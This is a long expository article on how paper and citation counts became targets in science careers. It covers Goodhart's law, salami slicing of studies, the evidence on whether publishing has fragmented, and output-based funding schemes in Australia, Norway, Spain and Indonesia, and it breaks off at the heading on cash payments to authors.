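# Publication counts and citation metrics as targets in science careers

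## How papers and citations became the measure of a scientist, 1955 to today

Scientists report their results in papers, most of which appear in journals or conference proceedings. A paper ends with a list of the earlier work its authors drew on, and each entry is a citation. Papers and citations are both easy to count. Universities look at the counts when they hire and promote, funding agencies look at them when they choose between applicants, and the field of bibliometrics studies them statistically. Critics have long objected that scientists adapt to the counting by cutting one study into several papers, citing themselves to raise their scores, and preferring small, safe additions to an established line of research over anything that might fail. To judge that objection, readers need to know something about what the numbers are and how committees came to rely on them.

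Paper counting and the pressure to publish both began well before the citation databases. Charles Babbage, the English computing pioneer, suggested counting papers in 1830 as a way to identify eminent scientists. He persuaded almost nobody, but comparing publication counts had become popular by the end of the century, according to the history excerpted in LaLIST's *the catalogue that made metrics and changed science* (2017). Leiden Madtrics' *Origin and evolution of the "publish or perish" phenomenon* traces the phrase to 1904 at the latest.

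### Garfield's index

Nobody had an easy way to find out whether other scientists had used a paper. Eugene Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, proposed one, mainly for a different purpose. He worried that scientists kept citing papers whose errors others had already pointed out, because the criticism had appeared in journals they never saw. American lawyers had solved a similar problem with Shepard's Citations, which since 1873 had listed, under each court case, the later decisions that affected it. Garfield wanted a similar index for science that would list, under every paper, all the later papers that cited it.

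He included a sample entry for a famous article by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress. Producing it meant checking the bibliographies of more than 500 later articles in a single journal, 23 of which cited Selye. No hiring committee could do that for every paper by every candidate, but with a published index the work had to be done only once. Garfield's company, the Institute for Scientific Information in Philadelphia, published the first Science Citation Index in 1964, in five volumes that covered 613 journals and 1.4 million citations, according to Grant's *SCI Celebrates 50th Anniversary*. In 1972 it covered 2,400 journals.

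The proposal already mentioned evaluation, but only in passing. Thinking of historians, Garfield remarked that the "impact factor" of a work, by which he then meant the influence of a single article, might be more indicative than a count of its author's publications. In *Citation Analysis as a Tool in Journal Evaluation* (1972), he ranked whole journals by their citations and recommended the rankings for studies of science policy.

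Committees had their own reasons to want such numbers. One was the scarcity of posts and money. The physicist Jorge Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005), wrote that limited resources often make quantification necessary, "even if potentially distasteful". Another was distrust of patronage. When a senior professor's word settles an appointment, the post can go to a protégé. *The Arithmetic of Prestige*, a Cairo Review essay otherwise hostile to metrics, concedes that "numbers can discipline patronage", and Baker (2025), in *The corrupting effects of academic citation metrics*, credits metrics with having countered nepotism and bias. A third was that the people who decide, or who have to defend a decision, often work outside the candidate's specialty.

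In 1971 Sharon Johnson, an assistant professor of biochemistry, learned that the University of Pittsburgh would not keep her on. It had given tenure to two men she considered comparable, and she sued for sex discrimination. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania examined the citation record of every professor in her department, correcting for self-citation and the number of co-authors. They concluded that her work equalled that of the full professors, according to *The Footnotes of Science* (Aaronson, 1975). The trial lasted 74 days and included 73 witnesses. In his ruling, *Johnson v. University of Pittsburgh* (1977), Judge Knox called the court "ill suited" to examine professors' credentials, but he also counted papers, comparing Johnson's nine with the 24 of a colleague hired at a higher rank. The citation analysis had given outsiders a way to check her research record, but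 the court sided with the university because of her teaching and the relevance of her research, which the analysis could not measure (Neely, 1977, *Court Makes a Decision on Johnson's Sex Discrimination Trail*).

### The measures

Five measures recur in promotion rules and in the research about them. The first four examples below use a researcher whose five papers have been cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 times.

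| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper count, whole counting | Every co-author of a paper gets credit for one full paper | Five papers count as 5 |
| Paper count, fractional counting | Each of a paper's n authors gets credit for 1/n of a paper | Two papers written alone, two with one co-author and one with three co-authors count as 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ¼ = 3¼ |
| Citation count | The total number of citations to a researcher's papers | 10 + 8 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 28 |
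| h-index | The largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each | Four papers have at least 4 citations, but only three have at least 5, so h = 4 |
| Journal impact factor | The average number of citations that a journal's recent articles (normally those of the previous two years) receive in a year | If 200 articles from 2023 and 2024 collect 600 citations in 2025, the impact factor is 600 / 200 = 3 |

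The choice between whole and fractional counting matters because a paper with ten authors adds ten papers to their combined records under whole counting, but only one under fractional counting. If teams grow, whole counts rise even when the number of papers published stays the same.

Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to fix the faults of simple totals. A paper count measures productivity but not importance, and a citation count can rest on one or two big hits, perhaps with many co-authors. The h-index rises only when a researcher has a series of papers that others cite. Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major American research university, and 18 for a full professorship. He warned in the same paper that a single number gives only a rough approximation of a scientist, which matters especially in decisions such as tenure.

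The journal impact factor describes the journal rather than the researcher, so an article in the example journal could have no citations at all. One practical advantage is that a committee can apply it to a paper published last month, before anyone has had time to cite it. *Citation Indexes for Retrieval and Research Evaluation* calls it the most widely used measure to come out of citation analysis, with libraries and faculty selection committees among its users. Close citation analysis of individual candidates seems to have spread less. In *Citation Analysis in Tenure Evaluation* (2000), Garfield asked the members of a specialist mailing list whether they knew of any university that used it the way he had described in the 1980s.

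### What promotion rules contain now

For *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (*Nature*, 2025), Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 190 academic institutions and 58 government agencies in 121 countries. They recorded which of 30 criteria each policy mentioned, and gave countries with more researchers more weight in the results.

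On that basis, 92% of policies used at least one quantitative measure of research output, and 77% used at least one qualitative measure, such as a judgement of a paper's quality or its benefit to society. The quantitative measures included patents as well as bibliometrics, and patents were the most common, appearing in 63% of policies. Publication counts appeared in just under 62%, journal indexing in 43%, and citations in 27%. The number of papers is therefore a formal criterion far more often than the number of citations, but nearly four in ten policies mention neither a required nor a desired number of papers.

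The evidence for regional differences is weak. In the Global South, 95% of policies used quantitative measures, against 84% in the Global North, but the variation within each group was so wide that the difference was not statistically significant. When Lim and colleagues looked at which criteria tend to occur together, they found that policies in the Global South, and in upper-middle-income countries, relied more heavily on a cluster of output metrics. These differences were no longer statistically significant when they excluded the ten countries with the most researchers, so a few large research systems may account for the pattern. Policies differed surprisingly little between disciplines.

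All these figures are based on policies that came through the personal networks of the Global Young Academy, an organisation of early-career scientists, and not from a random sample. The data also record only whether a criterion appears, so a policy that lists publications among twenty considerations looks the same as one that makes them decisive.

Individual rules show how wide that range is. At the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), the provost's office asks librarians for a citation report on each candidate for promotion or tenure, according to NJIT's *Citation Analysis*. The report, which may include the h-index, is one part of a larger file. Promotion to a professorship in Turkey once involved a thesis and an oral examination, but the authorities dropped the oral in 2016 and have since assessed only publication data, according to *Scientometric Rules as a Guide to Transform Science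 Systems* (2023). Ege, a Turkish state university, ranks journals by impact factor, divides them into four equal groups, and gives an article 50, 40, 30 or 20 points depending on its journal's group, as *Building Journal Impact Factor Quartile into the Assessment of Academic Performance* (2020) reports. If the points are added together, three articles in the lowest group score 60 points, more than the 50 for one article in the highest.

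### Goodhart's law

A researcher at Ege can do that sum too, which is the worry behind Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and his 1975 paper was about monetary policy. In his wording, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote of social statistics in the 1970s that the more heavily officials rely on a number for their decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two as independent discoveries and puts Campbell first. The familiar short version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about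 the auditing of British universities.

The slogan covers several different failures. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in 2018, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises their scheme. In all four, someone has a goal, such as good science, and uses a proxy for it, such as a publication measure.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy never matches the goal exactly. Suppose a scientist's paper count is the sum of ability and luck, where luck includes having a well-equipped laboratory or working in a field with short papers. A committee that picks the candidate with the highest count out of 200 is selecting partly for luck. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then for a candidate ten papers above the average, only five of the extra papers are due to ability, on average.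 This happens even when nobody cheats, and the committee can correct for it by discounting high counts.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy works over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Among people who write between one and five papers a year, those who write more may well be the better scientists. But someone who signs 70 a year is probably doing something else, such as lending their name to a large group's work. Judging ordinary candidates does little to prepare a committee for such cases.

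*Causal* Goodhart means mistaking correlation for cause. Strong departments publish a lot because they have able people, time and equipment. A dean elsewhere who notices the correlation and demands more papers may get them, but demanding papers doesn't provide the people, time or equipment that made those departments strong.

In the *adversarial* variant, which is the one most people have in mind, those under assessment know the rule and work against its purpose. The standard example comes from colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts that rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they would breed. The publishing equivalent is a researcher who splits one good study into three thin papers because the committee counts papers.

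How much harm a target does depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved this formally in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Which form holds depends on the tails of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. In science careers, a publication count that is usually off by a paper or two can stay useful under considerable pressure, but it is less likely to if a few people can multiply their counts tenfold without doing better science, because those people will fill the top of the ranking.

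### Three questions for the evidence

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and whether it has operated in a given case is a factual question. The short version of the law is a claim about a measure before and after it becomes a target, and it can be divided into three questions.

Making citation counts a target could only have spoiled them as a measure of quality if they once tracked it, and some early evidence suggests they did. In a survey of his profession published in 1957, the psychologist Kenneth Clark asked a panel of experts to name the most significant contributors to their field. Citation counts matched the panel's choices better than any other measure of output he tried. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole found that the citations of 120 university physicists correlated with their awards and with how well colleagues knew their work. Aaronson, who reported both results, worked for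 the company that sold the citation index, but he also reported the Coles' caveats that the scientists of Mendel's day ignored his work on heredity and that an author's reputation itself attracts citations. The second caveat weakens the evidence, because fame could raise citations, awards and expert opinion together. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* (2007) reports similar agreement between the h-index and peer evaluation. None of this is evidence that the number of papers a scientist publishes tracks quality, though promotion rules mention that number more often than citations.

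The most useful evidence on whether rewarding papers and citations changed scientists' behaviour comes from natural experiments, in which a rule change affects some researchers and not others. The unaffected group shows what would have happened without the change. Rising totals can't settle the question, because counts would have gone up without any reward as the number of scientists grew, teams got larger and publishing became easier. Surveys about the pressure scientists feel are weaker evidence than natural experiments, because people can resent a rule without acting on it.

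**Did the measure then track quality less well?** This question is the hardest to answer because it requires judging quality before and after the change without relying on papers or citations. A study that finds more papers and fewer citations per paper has only compared one proxy with another. The answer to the second question can also be yes while the answer to this one is no. If a university starts to pay for papers, it may get more of them from people who already had results they had not published, and those papers may be as good as the earlier ones.

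## Splitting one study into several papers, from 1981

Scientists can often lengthen their publication lists without doing more research by splitting one study into several papers. *The publishing game* (Broad, 1981), a news article in *Science*, apparently introduced the term "least publishable unit" for the smallest piece of work that a journal will accept as a paper. According to the summary in *Evaluation by Citation* (van Wesel, 2015), Broad reported that papers were getting shorter, that author lists were getting longer, partly because researchers added colleagues' names as a courtesy, and that scientists preferred four short papers to one long one.

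Salami slicing means splitting one coherent study into several papers to raise the publication count. Richardson (2024), in *Recent encounters with atom-thin salami slicing*, could find no use of "salami" for this practice earlier than a 1982 editorial in *Geoscience Canada*. Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Stalinist leader, had already used the term "salami tactics" for the way his communists cut up a rival party slice by slice. Garfield wrote in *Opting Out of the Numbers Game* that he had seen salami slicing in science himself, and he blamed it largely on excessive pressure to publish in quantity.

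### One trial, three papers

Suppose five researchers test a drug against vomiting after surgery. They give it to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Fifty patients vomit in the placebo group and 20 in the drug group. The researchers also record how sick the patients felt and how soon they went home. All of this would fit in one paper, but they write three, on vomiting, nausea and time to discharge. The second and third make little sense without the vomiting figures, so those figures appear in all three papers, none of which mentions the other two.

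Under whole counting, each author now has three papers instead of one. Under fractional counting, each author's credit still rises from 1/5 of a paper to 3/5. If scientists who would have cited the single paper cite all three, the authors' citations triple, and three papers can count towards each author's h-index. Three of the five authors can also be listed first, which in most disciplines is the place for whoever did most of the work.

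Now another team carries out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of all the trials of a treatment. Two other trials of the drug, also with 200 patients each, both found a reduction of only 10 per hundred. The team averages the results, weighting each report by its number of patients. If it mistakes the three papers for three trials, it counts the same patients three times and overestimates the reduction.

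| | Each trial counted once | Each paper counted as a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 30, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30, 10, 10 |
| Patients | 600 | 1,000 |
| Average reduction per hundred | 16.7 | 22 |

The estimated benefit is about a third too large. It also looks more certain than it is, because the margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, and 400 of these 1,000 patients are duplicates. If the sliced trial had been the least favourable of the three, the same mistake would have made the drug look worse than it is.

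Something similar happened with ondansetron, a drug for nausea and vomiting after surgery. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, noticed that one large trial of the drug had been published three times, and they searched systematically for other duplicates. Of the trials they found, 17% were covert duplicates, none of which cited the original report. The duplicates accounted for 28% of the patient data. Including them made the drug look 23% more effective, because trials with larger effects were significantly more likely to be published again. These papers repeated the same results rather than splitting them, but both practices distort an average in the same way.

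Acne research offers cases closer to slicing. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials*, a spot check from 2009, describes a trial whose main results appeared in a paper that did not indicate the researchers had measured anything else. Four months later, a second paper reported secondary outcomes, which were similar to the main ones and had much the same results. In another case, two papers reported a trial of a low-glycaemic diet without citing each other, which caused problems for a later meta-analysis. A third paper then analysed a subgroup of the same patients.

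Double counting may not be very common. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found only six instances among 1,194 articles that Korean meta-analysts had used, though these affected 6.9% of the meta-analyses. The researchers could recalculate two of the six affected results. Removing the duplicate changed one average effect from 2.14 to 2.01 and left the other unchanged. Reviewers can also guard against double counting by grouping all the reports of a study together. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* (Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires this. A shared trial registration number or recruitment period often shows that papers come from the same study. The harm therefore depends less on the number of papers than on whether their authors disclose the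 connection.

### The case for several papers

Speed is one good reason to split a study. A cancer trial can report early side effects long before five-year survival is known, and doctors shouldn't have to wait for the complete results to learn about them. Focus is another reason, since a paper that contains every outcome and subgroup can obscure its main finding. Even Chau and colleagues, who wrote an editorial against fragmented evidence, reject a rule of one paper per study. They would allow one coherent question per paper, provided that each paper identifies the parent study and cites the others from that study.

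Chau and colleagues' model for splitting a study is RAPIDO, a trial of treatment before surgery for rectal cancer. It led to separate papers on the main outcome, the safety and delivery of the treatment, the quality of the MRI scans, the pathology, the patients' quality of life and the risk of recurrence after five years. A surgeon and an MRI specialist would want different papers from that list. Writing too few papers can also leave results unpublished. Chau and colleagues cite an analysis of 280 large cancer trials with a total of 2,562 secondary outcomes, only 69% of which were published.

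Short papers also help junior researchers. If a doctoral student ran the laboratory work in a trial and a young statistician designed a new analysis, only one of them can be first author on a single paper. Two papers let a hiring committee see what each of them did. A small paper is also a manageable way to go through peer review for the first time.

This makes slicing hard to recognise from a count of papers. Chau and colleagues report that 46% of 191 randomised trials in high-impact journals led to further papers. Those trials produced 475 such papers within five years, an average of more than five each, and one trial accounted for 51. Some of these papers must resemble RAPIDO's and some the second acne paper, but the total doesn't show how many are of each kind.

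In *Is there such a thing as "Least Publishable Unit"?*, Budd and Stewart (2015) identified research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in three months of *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then searched the Medline database for other publications acknowledging the same grants. Each researcher had several publications from a single NIH grant. But a grant often pays for years of work on more than one study, so one would expect several papers per grant even from researchers who never split a study. Budd and Stewart also had no earlier period for comparison.

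In *Multiple publication on a single research study*, Bornmann and Daniel (2007) examined whether splitting a study brings more citations. They asked 96 applicants for a biomedical fellowship to list all the articles from their doctoral projects. The projects had produced between 1 and 16 articles, with a median of three. Projects with more articles collected more citations in total, and the increase was larger when the articles were longer.

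The result may have little to do with splitting, since a project that yields many findings gives its author more to write about and other researchers more to cite. The same caveat applies to a much larger study. *How Many Is Too Many?* (Larivière and Costas, 2016) found that among 28 million researchers, those with more papers had, on average, a higher share of them in the most-cited 1%. Good laboratories can produce both more papers and more highly cited ones. Still, neither result fits the idea that people with long publication lists have mostly filled them with insubstantial papers.

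A researcher who wants citations therefore has some reason to write fuller papers, even though splitting the work into thinner ones would raise their paper count. Publication counts appear in promotion policies more than twice as often as citations, so a thin paper can help a researcher get promoted even if nobody cites it.

### Has slicing grown?

Outright duplicates can be counted fairly directly. Van Wesel reports that Errami and Garner used software to compare biomedical texts, then checked the matches by hand. Duplicates rose about fivefold, from just under 0.2% of papers in 1975 to just under 1% in 2005. Slices are harder to detect because each has its own results and wording, so researchers have looked for indirect signs.

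*Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) contains the largest collection of such signs, drawn from databases covering more than 120 million papers. The average paper had 14.4 pages in 1950, 10.1 in 1990 and 8.4 in 2014. For most other measures, Fire and Guestrin used a subset of 22 million papers with at least five references, to exclude news items and letters. In that subset, the average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. The share of all papers that cited earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014. Researchers who started their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

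Fire and Guestrin took this as an example of Goodhart's law and concluded that the number of publications has ceased to be a good metric. Their trends are consistent with scientists splitting their work more and more, but also with several other explanations. Page counts depend on fonts, margins and journals' length limits, and the average falls if fields with short papers grow faster than the rest. Self-citation tends to rise when papers have more authors and longer reference lists, because there are more chances for a paper to cite earlier work by one of its authors. The rise from 1.55 to 4.05 papers is based on whole counting, so part of it could come from people putting their names on more papers without writing more.

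Fractional counting can separate these possibilities, because sharing credit raises only the whole count, while slicing raises the fractional count too. If four scientists each carry out one study a year and write it up alone, each has one paper a year by either method. If all four sign all four papers, each has four a year under whole counting but still only one, made up of four quarters, under fractional counting. If they also split every study in two, each has eight under whole counting and two under fractional counting.

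Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, looked for the rise in fractional output that slicing should produce. To avoid confusing researchers with similar names, they kept only authors with at least three initials, such as "Vleminckx-SGE", because two people seldom share the same surname and initials. That left 41,427 researchers in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who first published between 1900 and 1998 and were still publishing about fifteen years later. They counted each person's papers over those fifteen years and divided by the average number of co-authors, which approximates fractional counting.

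Whole counts had risen, as expected, but co-authorship had risen faster. The count adjusted for co-authorship was highest in the first half of the twentieth century and then declined overall. After 1980 it was flat or falling in most disciplines. The number of first-author papers per researcher had not risen either, and the most recent starters had one or two fewer than those who started around 1950. Fanelli and Larivière found a pronounced decline when they looked only at the first eight years of each career, when the pressure to publish may be strongest.

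Some fields and countries were exceptions. In chemistry, first-author papers per researcher rose from roughly three for those who started in 1980 to roughly five for those who started in 1998. In earth and space sciences, the number rose from roughly four to six. Output also grew quickly in Italy, Spain and Portugal, probably because scientists there moved from national journals to the English-language ones that the database covers.

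Fanelli and Larivière concluded that the belief in a flood of sliced and trivial papers is "likely to be incorrect or at least exaggerated". Some funders had already acted on that belief. The German Research Foundation limited the number of papers that applicants could list, and the Dutch national research assessment dropped its productivity category. Fanelli and Larivière warned that such rules might only push scientists to chase citations and prestigious journals instead.

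Their sample leaves out everyone who gave up publishing early, and it probably under-represents women, who more often change their surnames. It doesn't include China. Its most recent researchers started in 1998, and its categories are too broad to show what happened in computer science. But errors in matching names would mostly have merged two people into one, making later researchers look more productive than they were, so such errors can't explain why the figures didn't rise.

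In *Life Science's Average Publishable Unit (APU) Has Increased*, Cordero, de León-Rodriguez and colleagues (2016) examined by hand 1,464 research articles from ten leading biology and general science journals. They found that the typical article had grown, the opposite of what would be expected if scientists were dividing their work into ever smaller papers. Between 1993 and 2013, the average article went from 7 figures and tables to 14, from two panels per figure to four, and from eight pages to ten. The number of figures and tables rose by 59% even in the bottom quarter of articles, which are closer to a *least* publishable unit than the average article is.

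The main articles stayed at about seven figures and tables, and all the growth took place in the online supplements. When the *Journal of Neuroscience* stopped accepting supplements in 2010, its articles returned to roughly their old size. Cordero and colleagues suggest several causes, including cheap genetic sequencing, software that makes figures easy to produce, and reviewers who demand extra experiments. They also found that journals with higher impact factors published denser papers, so some authors may be packing more into a paper to get it into a prestigious journal. That would also be a response to a metric, but the opposite of splitting a study into several papers.

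### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree more about interpretation than about the facts. Fire and Guestrin found that people sign more papers and that author lists have grown, as did Fanelli and Larivière. But when Fanelli and Larivière divided the number of papers by the number of authors, the growth disappeared. Shared credit therefore explains most of the rise in individual publication lists better than slicing does, at least in rich countries up to about 2012. The growth in co-authorship could still be a response to counting, because adding a colleague's name takes almost no credit from the other authors when committees use whole counts. Fanelli and Larivière suspect that co-authorship has grown partly because of evaluation policies and partly because some research needs more people.

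The page counts don't conflict either. Fire and Guestrin averaged over every field and kind of journal, while Cordero and colleagues looked only at full research articles in ten selective journals, excluding short formats such as letters and reports. Papers can get shorter on average across science while getting longer in *Cell*. Counts of journal pages can also miss online supplements, where Cordero and colleagues found the extra figures and tables.

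Papers can get bigger even when researchers slice their studies. Suppose a typical biology project in 1993 produced seven figures and tables, all published in one paper. Twenty years later, with better machines and a larger team, a project produces 28, and the researchers split them evenly between two papers, each twice the size of the old one. Cordero and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It also weakens the conclusion that Fanelli and Larivière draw from flat output, because fractional output stays the same if each study takes twice as long as before and researchers split it into two papers. Fanelli and Larivière recognised that the effort behind each paper may have grown, but thought this would contradict the claim that science has fragmented unless papers had become both fewer and poorer. There is no contradiction if the studies themselves have grown.

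Averages can also miss a small group of heavy slicers. If one researcher in a hundred triples an average output by slicing, the average for all hundred rises by only 2%. Publication counts have a long tail. *Too much of a good thing?* examined 163,993 researchers in four medical topics and found that 99% of them had fewer than 20 publications from 2008 to 2012, while the most prolific had a median of 93. Long publication lists don't prove slicing, and some of the most prolific authors wrote mainly reviews or letters.

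Richardson's examples are clearer. Researchers at a dental college in Chennai published six articles within four months in the journal *Cureus*, all under the same ethics approval number. Each article related a different set of lower-jaw measurements to the patient's sex. In another example, at least 25 articles with a common co-author used the same X-ray pattern to describe dust samples. These examples show how far slicing can go before a journal objects, but not how common it is, because Richardson looked for extreme cases. The papers that people have more recently mass-produced from a single health survey don't show how common it is either.

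Even a clear increase in slicing would not show that hiring and promotion rules were responsible, because over the same decades large trials began to collect far more data than one paper can hold. The timing of the decline in paper length also fits poorly with an explanation based on metrics. By Fire and Guestrin's figures, the average paper lost about 1.1 pages per decade between 1950 and 1990, and about 0.7 per decade from 1990 to 2014. The faster decline came before the h-index existed, and mostly before formal evaluation by numbers spread in the 1980s. The pressure to publish is older than either, so these figures don't rule it out as a cause.

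A flat trend in output proves just as little about the effect of pressure to publish. As papers came to require more data and more reviewing, scientists might have published less each year without that pressure. The incentive could therefore have had a large effect that doesn't show up in a century of averages. Detecting it takes a natural experiment, and Italian scientists' publications have since made one possible on splitting studies into several papers.

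## Governments and universities that paid by the paper, from the 1990s

By the time Italy changed its rules for professors in 2012, governments and universities elsewhere had been tying money to publications for two decades. None of their rule changes was a clean natural experiment, because governments tend to change several things at once and usually apply a new rule to everyone. Researchers therefore have to look in other institutions or countries for an unaffected group to compare against.

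### Australia's funding formula

Australian universities receive public money as a block grant. In the 1990s the government set aside about 5% of it for research and research training, and divided this share by a formula that at first counted only universities' outside income. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and the government added publication counts to the formula in 1995, according to Butler (2004) in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*. The money went to the university rather than the author, and an article earned the same amount in any peer-reviewed journal. In 1996 one publication unit was worth A$761. By 2002 the government was distributing much more of its research funding by formula, and an article was worth A$3,307 and a book five times that.

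Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index into four quarters by the average number of citations their papers received. She calculated the share of the world's papers in each quarter that came from Australian universities. The table gives the percentage change in that share over two periods of equal length, one before and one after the reporting of publications began.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
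|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had risen no faster than before. Butler used the rest of Australian science as a comparison group. Hospitals, government research agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, received no money under the formula, and their output had no turning point in those years. University output grew in every field.

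That is good evidence that universities responded to the counting, with two reservations. A 1988 reform had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, so the sector was changing in other ways just before the formula arrived. The formula also favoured journals in the citation indexes, because auditors accepted all of them as peer reviewed but required universities to prove it for any other journal. Some of the extra articles might otherwise have appeared in journals outside the indexes, in which case Australians were writing less new material than the table suggests.

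More seriously, Butler charged that the quality of the work had suffered. She reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) that Australia's share of the index had grown by 25% in a decade while its citation impact fell behind that of other countries. Australia dropped from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993 in a ranking of 11 rich countries. She blamed a culture of evaluation in which money was distributed according to total publication counts, with little attention to impact.

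Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. They found that after the funding change Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and the average impact of its papers. They wrote that if paying for output had any effect on quality, the effect was positive.

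Much of the dispute is about timing. Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, summarising an earlier report by Butler, places the loss of ground in the second half of the 1980s and says that citations kept pace with publications in the 1990s. According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, Butler replied that universities had anticipated the policy and changed their behaviour well before it formally began. This reply has some support. The first payments that took account of publications, in 1996, used papers from 1993 and 1994, and Butler's 2003 paper compared two universities that had introduced their own research management strategies in the late 1980s. But if universities started responding at some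 unknown date before the rule, there is no clear "before" period for comparison, and the case loses much of its value as a natural experiment.

Butler also replied that Australians did publish more in high-impact journals, but that the increase was smaller than in low-impact ones. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, and these papers receive an average of 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. The 400 papers have 1,500 citations, or 3.75 each. If the four groups then grow by the percentages in the right-hand column of the table, the country has 598 papers and 1,994 citations, or 3.33 each. Total citations have risen by a third and the average has fallen by 11%, even though the country publishes more papers in the best journals.

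The same figures could please a government that cares about the total and alarm one that cares about the average. Some Australians, looking at the total, called Butler's data good news. She answered that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, which a publication count doesn't measure.

The example doesn't settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues say that the average rose too. Technical choices can produce disagreements of this kind. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff argues that an apparent decline of British science in the 1980s came from using a fixed set of journals, which missed new developments, and from fractional counting, which gave Britain less credit as its scientists worked more with foreigners. According to Gareev and Peker (2023) in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, Martin (2017) tried to explain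 in *When social scientists disagree* how the two Australian analyses could reach opposite conclusions, and thought that van den Besselaar and colleagues had somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

Gareev and Peker then looked for both patterns in Russian regions between 2009 and 2021. Regions where researchers published more also tended to have higher citation impact, as Butler's critics would expect. But they had a smaller share of their papers in the top quarter of journals, as Butler would expect. These Russian correlations don't show what happened in Australia, but they make it more plausible that both sides were partly right.

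A national trend is also only indirect evidence of how individual scientists made decisions. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, calls for a convincing link from the national rule to individual behaviour and back to the national result. Butler's own figures for single universities suggest that the incentive reached researchers unevenly, even though every university faced the same formula. Among 24 universities whose output grew faster in the second period than in the first, 15 grew most in the least-cited journals, but James Cook University grew most in the most-cited ones. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that counting publications raised Australian output, but only weak evidence that it lowered the impact of Australian research.

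A 1999 ministerial paper said that the funding formula had probably encouraged volume at the expense of quality, and proposed removing publications from it. The vice-chancellors objected. More than half of the universities received over 10% of their formula money through publications, and one received over 40%. The government left the proposal out of its final policy. Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and checking its list of publications cost more than the list earned.

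### Paying more for some papers than for others

When Norway linked university funding to publications in 2005, the designers of its scheme knew about Butler's findings. They divided journals and book publishers into two levels, as Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations*. The upper level contains leading outlets that together produce about a fifth of a field's publications worldwide, and papers there earn more points. The scheme also uses fractional counting, so a university earns fewer points for a paper if a co-author from another university is added.

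Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, found that Norwegian output rose, citation impact stayed stable, and researchers didn't move towards the lowest-impact journals. They concluded that Norway had avoided Australia's experience. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that their own evidence contradicts this conclusion. The objection depends on whether average impact in Australia fell or rose, which is disputed. If it fell, Norway's stable average looks like a success for its two-level scheme, but if it rose, Norway did worse with the more careful scheme. Schneider calls the later rise in Norway's citation impact "meagre", though politicians had mainly wanted more international publications, which they got.

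Spain had an even more selective rule. From 1989 it paid salary bonuses to individual researchers for articles in roughly the top third of journals in their subject. A Spanish study cited by Butler found that output in indexed journals then rose well above its long-term trend. Butler took this as support for her view that scientists respond to what a rule rewards. By her account, Spain achieved its aim of getting more papers into international journals.

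Indonesia's guidelines for academics in 2012 and 2014 encouraged publication in internationally indexed outlets without distinguishing journal articles from conference papers, which in many fields are shorter and easier to get accepted. Purnell found that conference papers then made up a rapidly growing proportion of Indonesia's output, far above the global norm, and that no other country in South East Asia had a similar increase. He measured the proportion rather than the number because the databases kept adding new conferences. He also checked the result in three databases.

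Conferences in the series that Indonesians used most also increasingly took place in Indonesia. Purnell's comparison with neighbouring countries is reasonable, but he inferred the motive from the timing and wording of the rules, and he is suitably cautious about it. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

### Cash for authors

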